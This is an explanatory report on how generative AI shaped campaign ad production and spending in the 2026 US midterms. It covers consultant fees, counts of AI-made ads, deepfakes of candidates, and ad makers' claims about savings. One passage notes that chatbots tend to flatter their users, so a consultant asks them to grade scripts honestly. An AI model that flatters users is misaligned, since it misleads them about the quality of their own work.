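# How generative AI changed the making of campaign ads in the 2026 US midterms

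## How campaign ads are made, paid for and shown

Campaign ads in the United States are short paid messages that candidates, parties and outside groups place on television, radio, streaming services and websites before an election. Outside groups are political action committees (PACs) and similar bodies separate from the candidates' own campaigns. In the November 2026 midterms, voters chose the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, most governors and thousands of state and local officials. Advertisers spent more than in any earlier election cycle. These were the first midterms since generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video from a written instruction or a sample, came into general use. The changes it could make depended on how campaigns already made their ads and where advertising money was spent.

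### From poll to finished spot

A spot is a single finished ad, usually 15 or 30 seconds long. Work on it starts with opinion research. The campaign's chief strategist uses polls and focus groups to decide what to say about the candidate and the opponent. Matthew Dowd, who held that job for George W. Bush in 2004, told ABC7 New York in 2016 that the campaign had decided early to present Bush as strong and decisive and John Kerry as a flip-flopper. The campaign then asks for ideas on one message from a media consultant, a firm hired to write and produce its ads and often to buy the airtime. The firm comes back with proposals and scripts, and the campaign picks one.

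Almost all campaigns hire consultants to do this work. *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017) found that in congressional races from 2010 to 2014, candidates' committees paid directly for only 0.8 percent of television advertising and bought the rest through consultants.

After the script is written, the production team makes a storyboard, a sequence of sketches or stock images that lays out the shots, according to *From Concept to Screen*, a guide by the production company C&I Studios. The team then uses archive material or shoots new footage. Archive ads come together quickly, the Republican strategist Doug Heye told ABC7, whereas a new shoot with the candidate has to wait for a gap in the candidate's schedule. Teams answering a rival's attack therefore often use old speeches, voter testimonials, stock footage and news clips under a new voiceover, according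 to TV Technology's *The Political TV Advertising Lifecycle*. An editor assembles a rough cut, and the consultant, the campaign and sometimes the candidate's spouse ask for changes. Campaigns seldom have time to show the finished ad to focus groups.

Legal review follows. Federal rules require the ad to state who paid for it and whether a candidate authorized it, and states add their own requirements. The production firm then sends the file to the media buyer, or straight to stations and platforms, in the format each accepts.

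Planning can take weeks or months, but the steps after script approval can go very fast. Beverly Boy Productions' *The Political Video Production Timeline*, a vendor's guide updated in March 2026, sets out a 48-hour schedule: four hours to line up crew and location, eight for the shoot, eighteen for editing and revisions, ten for compliance and eight for final delivery. The company sells this service and assumes crews are already on standby, so the schedule is closer to a best case than to an average. The political scientist Larry Sabato told TV Technology that in 1981 a new ad took a week or longer to make and ship. Software that replaced the shoot and sped up the edit would shorten the first 30 hours of the schedule, but generating pictures faster would do little to shorten the 18 hours of legal checks and delivery.

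### How consultants earn their money

Campaigns pay production costs to make an ad and airtime costs to show it on television, streaming or online. Consultants earn money from both, through production fees, retainers and a commission on airtime.

Typical rates are hard to establish because consultants guard them and campaigns do not have to itemize commissions in federal filings. The fullest published account is still the Center for Public Integrity's *Airtime Is money* (2006), which covers the 2004 cycle, so its figures are about twenty years old. The standard commission then was 15 percent of the ad buy, though it was negotiable. The Republican consultant John Brabender quoted a range of 7 to 13 percent, sometimes with an added retainer in smaller races. Firms that bought airtime but made no ads took 2.5 to 4 percent. One congressional campaign in a safe seat paid its media firm mainly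 in monthly installments of $3,000. A Hollywood firm that made ads for Senator Chuck Grassley said film crews cost $15,000 to $30,000 a day, with writing and editing extra.

Campaign consultants most commonly charged a commission. In a 2009 survey that Martin and Peskowitz cite, about 54 percent of consultants often charged a percentage of spending, 44 percent often charged a flat fee and 35 percent often took a bonus for winning.

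The commission grew out of the way stations priced their time. Agencies could buy time at a discounted "net" rate, charge clients the "gross" rate, and keep the difference, according to Campaigns & Elections' *It's an All-Out Commission War*, written after the 2012 cycle. At 15 percent, a campaign paying $100,000 gross sends $85,000 to the station and $15,000 to the consultant. Online advertising had no such discount, since anyone could generally get the net rate, so digital firms added a markup. This led to a dispute with television consultants, who argued that whoever made an ad should earn the commission wherever it ran.

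Barack Obama's 2004 Senate campaign paid its media firm $6.2 million, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Of that, $5.7 million went to airtime, $409,000 to production and $80,500 to consulting fees. (The firm also kept an undisclosed share of the airtime money as commission.) If a new tool had cut the production bill in half, the campaign would have saved about 3 percent of the total. Media consultants can also earn more from airtime than from production. Representative Martin Frost's media firm and its buyer charged 15 percent of a $1.1 million airtime buy that year, or $165,000, compared with $92,000 for production and consulting combined. A firm paid this way can lose a good deal of production work and still keep most of its income, as long as the client keeps buying airtime.

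Critics have long seen a conflict of interest in this. Doug Bailey, a former Republican consultant, told the Center that ad makers earn more when a client buys more airtime, and advise accordingly. David Axelrod, Obama's consultant, replied that a consultant who drained a campaign's funds would lose the race. Martin and Peskowitz's findings partly support Bailey. They compared what campaigns paid their consultants with the estimated cost of the airtime, and found that inexperienced candidates paid higher markups than experienced ones, and PACs paid higher markups than candidates. The same candidate typically paid a lower markup the second time. Airtime alone made up just over a quarter of congressional campaign spending in those years, or 47 percent with the consultants' part included.

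This system works poorly for small campaigns. Brabender said a $1 million account might take as much work as a $5 million one. The Republican digital strategist Patrick Ruffini told Campaigns & Elections that a $20,000 online budget would go almost entirely to the consultant, leaving little to run ads.

### The 2026 market and connected TV

In June 2026 AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, projected that spending on airtime, excluding production, would reach $11.6 billion in the 2025–26 cycle. That is up from $8.9 billion in the 2022 midterms and $11.2 billion in the 2024 presidential cycle. Broadcast television would receive $5.6 billion, and connected TV (CTV), which is television watched over the internet, would receive $2.7 billion.

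Lower forecasts were still being cited in October, when *The AI Election Ad Surge* (Sridhar, 2026) put the total at $10.4 billion to $10.8 billion. The upper figure was AdImpact's projection from September 2025, before expensive statewide races in Ohio, Texas and Maine raised its estimate. The lower figure came from another forecaster, Kinetiq. Campaigns & Elections' *The $10 Billion Midterms* describes it as an average across broadcast, cable, CTV, digital and radio, while Kinetiq Political Insights' *The $10 Billion Midterm* (2026) labels it a base case built on data through February 23. Much of the gap between forecasts therefore comes from when each was made. Different counting methods may explain some of the rest, since EMARKETER's *$11B midterm ad race may drive record CPMs in key battlegrounds* gives $11.65 billion for 2024, well above AdImpact's figure for the same cycle.

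All the forecasts were too low. Final ad spending was $12.06 billion, according to the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Midterm Political Ad Spending Hits Record $12.06 Billion* (2026). About $3.02 billion of that went to down-ballot races, the contests below the top of the ticket, according to AdImpact data reported in Greenwood's *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (2026).

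Connected TV (CTV) lets campaigns pay for a narrower audience than broadcast television does. A broadcast station sells ads across its whole coverage area, which doesn't follow district lines. In 2002 Jim Humphreys, a candidate for Congress in West Virginia, spent $766,000 on 610 airings on Washington, D.C., stations whose signals reached only the eastern tip of the state, so nearly everyone who saw the ads lived outside it. On CTV, a buyer can match ads to a voter file, the list of registered voters, and pay by the thousand views. A candidate for county office can therefore buy a small number of ads for selected households without paying to reach a whole metropolitan area. Point Blank Political, an advertising vendor, notes that automated buying usually has smaller minimum purchases and more precise targeting than deals made directly with a publisher.

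At a hypothetical price of $30 per thousand views, showing a spot ten times to each of 5,000 households would cost $1,500. A day with Grassley's film crew would have cost at least ten times that at the rates of twenty years ago. Many crews charge less than a Hollywood firm, but for a buyer this small, making the ad can easily cost more than showing it.

Political spending on CTV rose from $1.09 billion in 2022 to $2.34 billion in 2024, according to AdImpact figures in The Current's *CTV set to fuel record U.S. political spending in 2026* (2025). *Political Ad Spending Nears $12 Billion* (Katz, 2026) reports that streaming passed cable in 2026 to become the second-largest destination for campaign money, and that broadcast and cable together fell to about 61 percent of spending through October 28, from nearly 72 percent in 2022. These totals don't show how much of the growth came from small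 buyers, because they combine Senate campaigns' purchases with those of school board candidates. The argument that CTV opened television to small campaigns is based on its pricing, not on a count of buyers.

### Which stages generative tools can take over

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft and translate scripts. Image generators can produce storyboard frames and substitutes for stock photographs.

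Ad makers can use AI video generators instead of filming. In June 2026 Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, ran an online ad in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, appears to wear a dress and sing a parody of "My Favorite Things." Tuquero (2026) reports in *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* that he did neither. The ad is a deepfake, meaning realistic synthetic video or audio of a real person doing or saying something they did not. Adrian Shelley of the advocacy group Public Citizen told Tuquero that making such a fake once required a full movie studio. The same kind of software can also produce uncontroversial footage, such as a street or a factory floor.

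Voice generators can produce an ad's voiceover. *AI Audio Generation for Political Campaigns*, a guide from the Democratic-aligned venture fund Higher Ground Labs, describes three ways to use one such product, ElevenLabs. It can read a script aloud in a stock voice, convert a recording of one speaker into another voice while keeping the intonation, or clone a particular person's voice from samples. The fund's testers got better results from converting a recording than from generating speech from text, which left small oddities of pacing and pronunciation. They advised campaigns to begin with internal demos and social media, and to avoid imitating real people without express permission.

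Sridhar writes that after the edit, the tools can turn one approved ad into hundreds of versions for different audiences. The campaign still chooses the message, approves the cut and is responsible for its legality.

### Where campaigns stood in 2024

In 2024, most campaigns kept generative AI out of the ads viewers saw. *Promise and Peril*, a Center for Democracy & Technology study (Jackson and Harper, 2025, cited by Tuquero), found that campaigns were wary of the technology because they expected the press and the public to react badly.

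The American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) commissioned a survey of 200 current and former members, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. The most common use of AI, at 32 percent, was drafting proposals, presentations and other material for clients, and few respondents used it for creative content, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*. Only 9 percent thought AI had played a very significant role in the 2024 election, while 43 percent called its role moderate and another 43 percent called it minimal. The AAPC Foundation's *2024 AI Member Survey Executive Summary* (2025) reports that daily users viewed AI's role in the election favorably, by a net 23 points, while non-users viewed it unfavorably, by a net 56 points.

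Woolley and Trauthig (2024) interviewed digital political marketers and concluded in *Self-Regulation Won't Prevent Problematic Political Uses of Generative AI*, published in July 2024, that AI was already a core campaign tool. This is compatible with the account of a slow start if most of the use was in the office, since a firm can rely on a chatbot every day for memos and first drafts without ever airing a synthetic image. By June 2026 the reluctance seemed to be fading. Isabel Linzer, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery had done much to normalize it.

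## Counts of AI-made ads on the air

The best evidence that campaigns lost their reluctance to use AI is a running count of AI-made ads by the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), a Wesleyan University research group that tracks political advertising on television and online. The group uses AdImpact's data and classifies an ad as AI-made if its makers used AI tools to generate or enhance at least part of it.

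### The count from May to November

In the 2024 cycle, the Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads. In its first count for 2026, published on May 28, it found 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending, and 20 of the ads had first run since the beginning of April. On September 4 it raised the figures to 164 ads and just under $80 million. The October count covers spending through October 11, by which time the ads had run in 34 states, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

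| Count | Ads | Airtime spending | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| October 11 | 220 | over $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The remaining ads came from independent candidates and from groups not clearly aligned with a party. Republican sponsors accounted for a larger share of the money than of the ads, with 83 percent of the money in September and 88 percent in October. The October figure comes from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

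After the election, Deck (2026) reported a higher total in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. Deck credits the figure to Tuquero's reporting for the journalism institute Poynter but does not name who did the counting. Deck says this is more than 3,000 times what campaigns spent promoting such ads in 2024. That is consistent with Wesleyan's figure for 2024, so the new total probably comes from the same list. If so, campaigns spent another $50 million promoting AI-made ads in roughly the last three weeks before the vote.

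Deck also writes that 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is harder to reconcile with the earlier counts. Raising the share from 81 to 90 percent would have taken about 200 more ads, all of them Republican, nearly doubling the list in under a month. The 90 percent is more likely the Republican share of spending, which was already 88 percent in October.

Some of the growth comes from more thorough checking. In May 2026 the project's coders, who watch ads and record what is in them, had only just started checking for AI, and the researchers were looking mainly for deepfakes. By September they were looking for other AI visuals too. The 2024 figure is also a weak baseline, because the project described its AI tracking in May 2026 as a new line of analysis and probably did no comparable tracking in 2024. But even with the limited checking in May, the total was already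 about 400 times the 2024 figure, and better detection can't plausibly explain a difference of that size.

### How an ad gets on the list

Federal rules do not require advertisers to disclose their use of AI, so the researchers have no official record to work from. They count an ad if it carries a disclaimer saying that its makers used AI, if a news organization or AdImpact has reported that it contains AI material, or if one of the project's coders flags it as likely to use AI and the team confirms it. The spending total is the sum of AdImpact's estimates of what sponsors spent to show these ads.

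Apart from the disclaimers, all of this evidence depends on someone noticing that an ad used AI. Franz said in May that the project could catch obvious deepfakes but missed less obvious uses. Nothing on screen shows that a chatbot drafted the script. A good synthetic narrator sounds much like a hired one, and generated footage of a factory floor can pass for stock. Rogelberg gives the example of a handshake, a filler shot that an editor would otherwise take from a stock library and that few reporters would write about.

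The 220 ads are therefore a minimum, as the researchers say in every release. The true number is unknown, but it could be several times higher because most political consultants now use AI tools every week.

The missing ads also probably differ from the ones on the list. Reporters notice a fabricated depiction of an opponent in a Senate race, but not a county commissioner's positive ad with an AI-generated sunrise in the background. The list therefore probably overrepresents attack ads and statewide races, and underrepresents the small campaigns that might gain most from cheap production. Adding more ads to the list would raise the minimum count but might not correct this imbalance.

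The share of ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 to 27 percent between May and October, even as the number of labeled ads rose from about 16 to about 59. The May list came largely from searches for disclaimers. Coders later began adding unlabeled ads, which lowered the labeled share. Advertisers may also have become less open about using AI, but these figures can't distinguish that from the change in how coders found ads.

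The 27 percent figure also does not measure how many advertisers obeyed the law. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of the missing disclosures to differences among state laws, which do not require some sponsors to disclose their use of AI. The labeled share of all AI-made ads, including those nobody has spotted, is probably below 27 percent, because labeled ads are the easiest to find.

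Advertisers also spent more on airtime for unlabeled ads. In September these ads made up 69 percent of the list and 78 percent of the spending. Average spending was roughly $550,000 per unlabeled ad and $350,000 per labeled one.

The count can overstate the role of AI because it includes an ad and all its airtime even if AI supplied only a few seconds of the ad. Some of the 220 ads were surely made only partly with AI, although headlines about "AI-generated ads" suggest that AI made them entirely.

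### What the dollars measure

The totals cover spending on airtime. They don't include what sponsors spent on making the ads or saved by using AI. Campaigns paid the $137 million to television stations, streaming services and websites to show ads that contained some AI material, and showing conventionally filmed ads in the same slots would have cost just as much. Rogelberg calls AI in political ads "a nine-figure budget line," but the $137 million was not spent on AI itself.

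At the old standard commission of 15 percent, $137 million of airtime would bring consultants about $20 million, however they made the pictures.

Spending of $137 million on 220 ads averages about $620,000 per ad. That average is not the price of an AI-made ad, and it probably isn't typical, because airtime spending is so uneven. If 20 ads in the most expensive races had $5 million each behind them, the other 200 would average $185,000, and many of those could have run online for a few thousand dollars.

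Advertisers spent more than $112 million on the Texas Senate race between September 8 and September 27, and outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of that, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. The project also reported that the Republican nominee, Ken Paxton, had spent only $90,000 of campaign money on advertising between mid-June and August 9. An ad that Paxton's campaign posted online could become famous with almost no airtime, while an outside group could spend millions airing an ad that few journalists mentioned.

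Average spending per ad also changed over time, from about $600,000 in May to under $490,000 in September and $620,000 in October. Between the last two counts, the list grew by 56 ads and total spending rose by $57 million. That is about $1 million for each new ad, although some of the money must have gone to ads already on the list. Any ad that started in the second week of October had only a few days of spending in the count.

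### The claim that AI took a quarter of ad spending

*Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, October 19, 2026) reported that AI-made ads accounted for nearly a quarter of all spending on midterm ads. That cannot be a correct reading of Wesleyan's count, because it is inconsistent with Wesleyan's totals.

By August 9, advertisers had spent $2.98 billion on races for the House, the Senate and governor. A quarter of that is about $750 million, more than five times the spending on AI-made ads that the project had found by October. Dividing the October figure by the August total gives 4.6 percent, which overstates the share because total spending grew enormously in between. The September figure is a fairer match for the August total and gives 2.7 percent.

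Total spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), and $137 million is about 2 percent of that. If the post-election figure of $187 million is right, it is about 1.6 percent of the final $12.06 billion, though that total also includes thousands of down-ballot contests that get less scrutiny for AI.

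If $137 million were nearly a quarter of the total, the total would be about $570 million. Senate advertisers alone spent close to $500 million in less than three weeks of September.

A quarter of $7 billion is $1.75 billion, so an undercount could explain the gap only if the project missed more than nine in every ten dollars spent on AI-made ads. That is conceivable if an AI-drafted script is enough to make an ad AI-made, and the real share might then be even higher than a quarter. But nobody has measured it, and an ordinary filmed ad that a chatbot helped to word is hardly what Wilkins means by "slop." For ads in which viewers or reporters could see the AI, the evidence supports a share of about 2 or 3 percent.

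### What the tools were used for

In May, Franz gave the example of an ad from the race for governor of Maine that shows a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats the candidate on the back. Showing an opponent next to someone the audience dislikes became a common use of AI. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to show their opponents alongside Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

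The Texas Democrat James Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). In March, the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released an ad in which Talarico appears to read out old posts from the social network X. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found that the ad used fake footage to present real posts.

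Citizens for Sanity's June parody song was one of six ads with AI material that the group posted over several days. PolitiFact reported that in another, a lifelike Talarico seems to talk about reckoning with "my whiteness, my masculinity" while a woman hurries three children past and warns them not to make eye contact.

Paxton's campaign went further in the autumn. In *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, Rahmanan (2026) describes its ad, in which a synthetic Talarico sits at a desk, rewrites the Book of Genesis to include six genders and adds a self-portrait with a crown. The figure writes in crayon and delivers an invented monologue on God and gender.

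In the March ad, the committee gave a synthetic face and voice to words that Talarico had actually written, so a viewer could correctly believe that he wrote the posts while wrongly believing that the video was real. Paxton's campaign made up the words as well. Both ads are deepfakes, and each would count as one AI-made ad, as would a spot whose only synthetic element is a handshake.

Other ads were more cartoonish. Rahmanan describes videos by Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor of New York, in which Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani garden together while plotting to raise costs. In an Ohio ad, an AI-generated Sherrod Brown, the Democratic candidate for Senate, arrives uninvited at a birthday party and eats the leftover cake.

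None of the real people in these scenes would have agreed to take part, so ad makers once had to use a lookalike, a drawing or a doctored photograph. In ads like these, AI cut the cost of a shoot and also made practical a kind of attack that few campaigns could have produced before. Savings on ordinary footage may matter just as much to the business of making ads, but the Wesleyan list captures that part of the change least well.

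Talarico, who won the seat, answered with conventional ads. In one, he walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the Republican attacks and says the truth about Paxton is bad enough without AI. Another carries the notice "Made by humans, not AI," according to Shuham (2026), in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

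Through October 11, Republican sponsors outspent Democratic ones on AI-made ads by at least seven to one. Republicans also spent more on Senate advertising overall, but that lead was far too small to explain the gap. Between September 28 and October 11, pro-Republican sponsors spent $267 million on Senate races, about 36% more than the $196 million spent by pro-Democratic sponsors.

Ridout told Rogelberg that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. Republican leaders, especially President Donald Trump, have loudly supported building AI infrastructure, so Republican voters are more likely to be indifferent to an AI-made ad or approve of it. Polling supports this explanation only weakly. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) cites a survey in which 22 percent of Republicans called AI mostly good and 27 percent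 called it mostly bad. Republicans were less negative than the public as a whole, but still negative on balance, so the explanation requires a modest difference in opinion to produce a very large difference in behavior.

The Trump administration's AI imagery, which Linzer credited with normalizing the practice, may matter more than voters' opinions. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (April 2026) traces Republicans' aggressive use of AI back to the White House digital team. Republicans also told Axios that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials, but that applies equally to Democrats and so can't account for a gap between the parties.

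A few sponsors could account for some of the Republican total. By mid-April the Republican senatorial committee had made more than half a dozen AI-made spots against Democrats, including one in the style of a video game about the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan. The May list had about 23 Republican ads, so if it included all the committee's spots, one organization supplied more than a quarter of them. By October the list had about 178 Republican ads, and the same number of spots would have been a much smaller share. The use of AI must therefore have spread to more sponsors, although the number of campaigns that adopted it cannot be determined from the party shares.

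Shuham reports that Democrats were shunning AI-made ads and presenting the Republican ones as the mark of a party that does not care about the truth. A candidate who runs on "Made by humans, not AI" can't easily use a deepfake later. Many Democrats made this choice during the year, after candidates of both parties had used AI in the Texas primaries. The Texas Tribune (2026) described candidates there using it in February to mock opponents and dramatize attacks.

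The way ads get on the list may widen the gap further. If Democratic firms mostly used AI for scripts, translations and background shots, and Republican firms used it to fabricate footage of opponents, the project would list far more of the Republican work. Surveys of consultants also show heavier AI use among Republicans, so the gap is probably real. But the seven-to-one ratio covers only the ads that people noticed, and the ratio among all AI-made ads could be much smaller.

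## What ad makers report about cost and speed

Almost all the evidence on whether AI made ads cheaper or faster to produce comes from ad makers themselves, in interviews and trade columns. The airtime totals don't measure production cost or speed. Most of these ad makers describe large savings. One experienced ad maker says AI has lengthened his working week, although he had earlier given one of the clearest examples of a spot that AI made quick and cheap to produce.

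### One spot through production

The Republican firm FP1 Strategies made "Name That Nancy," a 30-second online ad, for a super PAC (an outside group that can raise unlimited sums) backing Alan Wilson in South Carolina's Republican primary for governor. In the ad, game show contestants hear a quotation and guess whether it came from Representative Nancy Mace, one of Wilson's rivals, or Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House. FP1 generated the studio, audience and contestants with AI, according to *‘A Parody Tool’*, an October 2025 interview in Campaigns & Elections. "We literally used AI to create it in a day," said Trent Wisecup, whom the firm had just named creative director. The client paid only the firm's production fee.

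Most of the saving came from not having to film. FP1 would have had to hire actors, build a set and spend about a week shooting the same scene. Avoiding filming was harder in the previous cycle. In Campaigns & Elections' *An AI-Driven Launch Ad*, the Democratic ad maker Cayce McCabe described a launch video for Peter Dixon, who was running for the House in California's Silicon Valley. McCabe's team filmed Dixon for a day, then spent two days editing the footage into stylized scenes with AI and conventional effects software. The video cost about $60,000. McCabe said at the time that AI was good at replacing stock images but nowhere near ready to replace filming.

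Voiceovers and rough cuts also take less time. Some ad makers now use a synthetic voice in the rough cut, so the client can hear the ad before anyone pays a narrator. If the client dislikes a generated shot, an editor can generate another the same day, whereas changing a filmed shot can mean bringing back the crew.

AI helps less with scripts. Melanie McGhee, a producer at Mean Green Media, said on a podcast summarized in AAPC's *From Hard Drives to Hyper-Personalization* that AI can write a first draft, but that it is stilted and reads like corporate language. Somebody also has to choose the message. The whole idea of FP1's ad was to compare Mace with Pelosi, which depended on finding quotations that could plausibly have come from either of them.

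Fact-checking still takes as long as it did before generative AI. Dale Leal (2026) reports in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that even the Ken Paxton campaign's ad in which a synthetic James Talarico rewrites Genesis used remarks Talarico really had made, though it put them in an implausible setting. A notice 20 seconds into the ad says that AI generated some of the video. So the campaign still needed a researcher to find the remarks, and it had to approve a label that a filmed ad would not have needed.

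Generated footage also creates new decisions for the lawyers and the client. For an ad about a constitutional referendum in North Dakota, McGhee's team identified a Republican lawmaker by a red tie and a gray suit and never showed a face, to avoid deepfakes. McCabe had to make sure the scenes from Dixon's past looked like the right parts of Kenya and Afghanistan. FP1 once published AI-generated testimonials for President Trump's tax and spending law, including one from a woman wading through a swamp with an alligator in her arms. Wisecup said that the firm made them to show potential clients it was experimenting, and that it "would never run" such an ad in a real campaign.

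These remaining steps can take most of the time. If AI cut the first 30 hours of Beverly Boy Productions' 48-hour schedule to four, the ad would still take 22 hours, more than 80 percent of it for compliance and delivery. The actual saving would be smaller, because the 30 hours include the client's revisions. Once generation takes only a few hours, a faster video model makes little difference to when the ad can run.

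### The savings they report

Phil Vangelakos, managing partner of the Republican firm Push Digital Group, said in Campaigns & Elections' *The Republican Digital Firm Making a Big Bet on AI* that a "traditional TV guy" would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for a production that a single employee could now do with AI in a few hours. That made the work affordable for a state house race. The firm, which had mostly worked on larger statewide campaigns, had started taking down-ballot clients.

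Vangelakos was speaking at the launch of Push AI, Push Digital's own set of AI services. Campaigns & Elections' *Push Digital’s Wesley Donehue Exits Firm For ‘New Endeavor’* dates the launch to the summer of 2025, so the figures are more than a year older than the general election campaign. Vangelakos did not tie them to a particular ad. A month later, Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* repeated the figures, but it quoted the same interview, so it is not a second source.

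A spokesperson for the National Republican Senatorial Committee made a more modest claim in the autumn of 2025, telling NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that AI could save "thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work." The committee had recently released an attack ad against Roy Cooper, the Democratic candidate for Senate in North Carolina, that it had made entirely with AI. It did not say what the ad cost. The spokesperson added that the committee still needed smart, talented operatives to make effective ads.

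David Naffis runs Adwave, a company that sells television advertising to small businesses and local campaigns. In *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad*, published in Campaigns & Elections, he wrote that AI cuts production from weeks to hours and that an entry-level ad now costs hundreds of dollars. This fits what Vangelakos said about labor. Five hours of an employee's time, at a hypothetical $150 an hour, would cost $750. But a basic $750 ad may differ a great deal from one that once cost $30,000, both in quality and in how much advice comes with it, so the price of the same ad hasn't necessarily fallen that far.

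Mark Meckler, president of the conservative group Convention of States Action, made the strongest claim. In March 2026 he told the California news site Davis Vanguard, in *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections*, that a skilled user could make a network-quality commercial in a couple of hours at almost no cost, and that it would be as good as an ad from a candidate with $50 million in the bank. He did not name an ad that met this description. His claim was partly an argument for cutting out consultants, since he also called the consulting class a cancer on politics and predicted that AI would eliminate its fees for placing ads.

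Steve Caplan, who teaches political advertising at the University of Southern California, said in *LA mayoral candidate Spencer Pratt reposts scathing AI-generated ad* that AI-made ads are cheap and fast, that campaigns can respond to an attack in hours, and that consultants hate spending money on production. That dislike makes sense for firms that earn a commission on airtime. Caplan gave no prices.

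The ad that prompted Caplan's comments has no public price either. It shows Pratt as a Batman-like hero saving Los Angeles. According to CBS News, the filmmaker Charles Curran made it with AI and visual effects, independently of any official campaign committee, and has not disclosed who financed it. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) reported that Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for the whole ad campaign that included the deepfake of Talarico singing in a dress. The cost of making that video remains unknown.

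Some campaigns chose AI for its look. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York used AI to show him driving a subway train, trading stocks and cleaning windows. His spokesperson, Rich Azzopardi, told NOTUS that commercials for the New Jersey governor's race were filling the city's airwaves and that the campaign wanted something cartoonish enough to stand out. Such a campaign might choose AI even if it saved no money.

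### An ad maker who works longer

*AI Didn't Make Me Faster. It Made Me Better* (Wisecup, 2026), a column published a week after the 2026 election, contradicts the usual view that AI saves time. By Wisecup's account, before he used AI he could write a script in about five minutes that a client would approve. After ten months with the major language models, he was working longer and harder than ever, in a process he called "labor intensive – achingly so." He described still working at 4:12 in the morning, with no deadline and no client waiting.

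For a big ad, Wisecup runs the script through Gemini, Google's language model, which he has trained on 125 of his own award-winning ads. He revises the script until Gemini gives it an A. Because chatbots tend to flatter their users, he also submits the script to Claude, Anthropic's model, and tells both to grade honestly. He keeps a script only if both give it top marks.

On the most important projects, he then tests the script on simulated voters. He has the software create a man and a woman of the kind the candidate needs to win over, each with a marital status, an occupation and a hometown. He uses an image generator to give them faces so he can picture the people he is writing for. He tries ad concepts and sequences of messages on them, and he wrote that the results rival the best focus groups he has attended.

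Wisecup admits that he has often bristled at colleagues' criticism of his ads. He finds criticism easier to accept from a machine, so he revises more, which accounts for part of the extra work.

He thinks most political agencies instead use AI to do their existing work faster, and that they are missing its real value. His column is therefore weak evidence against the savings other firms report.

David Kanevsky, founder of the Republican firm 3D Strategic Research, told NOTUS in 2025 that AI would make consultants more efficient at background work such as data analysis and writing memos, but would not show up in the ads voters see. The Wesleyan count has since proved him wrong about the ads. Topher Williams, founder of the Democratic firm Flatirons Strategies, warned campaigns against hiring a consultant who uses AI for every post, image and video. His objection was about what the client gets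 for its money, so it would apply even if AI saved the consultant a lot of time.

### How both accounts can be true

Wisecup's two accounts concern different stages of the work. In 2025 he described producing footage, where AI replaced actors, a set and a week of filming. In 2026 he mainly discussed scripts and testing. Since a script took only five minutes, AI could save almost no time there, but it could produce many extra drafts.

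AI also changes who does the work. As an invented example, suppose a conventional spot takes a six-person crew one eight-hour day, an editor 18 hours and a writer five minutes, for a total of about 66 hours. If one employee generates and edits the AI version in 10 hours, and the writer spends eight hours grading and revising the script, the total falls to 18 hours, a cut of more than 70 percent. A creative director can therefore spend more time on an ad that takes far less labor overall.

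Campaigns can now use AI for some steps they used to skip. They seldom had time to show a finished ad to a focus group, but a simulated panel is available at any hour. Republican strategists were already using commercial versions by the spring of 2026. Axios reports that one of them, Aaru, builds pools of AI agents that simulate voters and can predict how real ones may react to an ad. Users told Axios that it was much faster and cheaper than traditional polling. A firm that did no testing before will still spend more time on it now, even if each test is fast.

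Naffis describes a similar temptation in production, where campaigns are inclined to make more variants of an ad when each takes only minutes. Naffis cautions, "Fifty versions of a muddled message are still a muddled message." Someone also has to review each version, so firms can spend the time they save on extra versions, and a campaign's production bill can stay the same even as the cost of each ad falls.

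Whether AI "saves time" also depends on whether the speaker means working hours or calendar days. Caplan's point about rapid response is about calendar days, since a campaign answering an attack cares how soon its reply can air and may gladly pay someone to work through the night. Vangelakos was talking about billable hours, which a firm needs to keep down when it charges a state house candidate a low fee.

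### How far to trust the testimony

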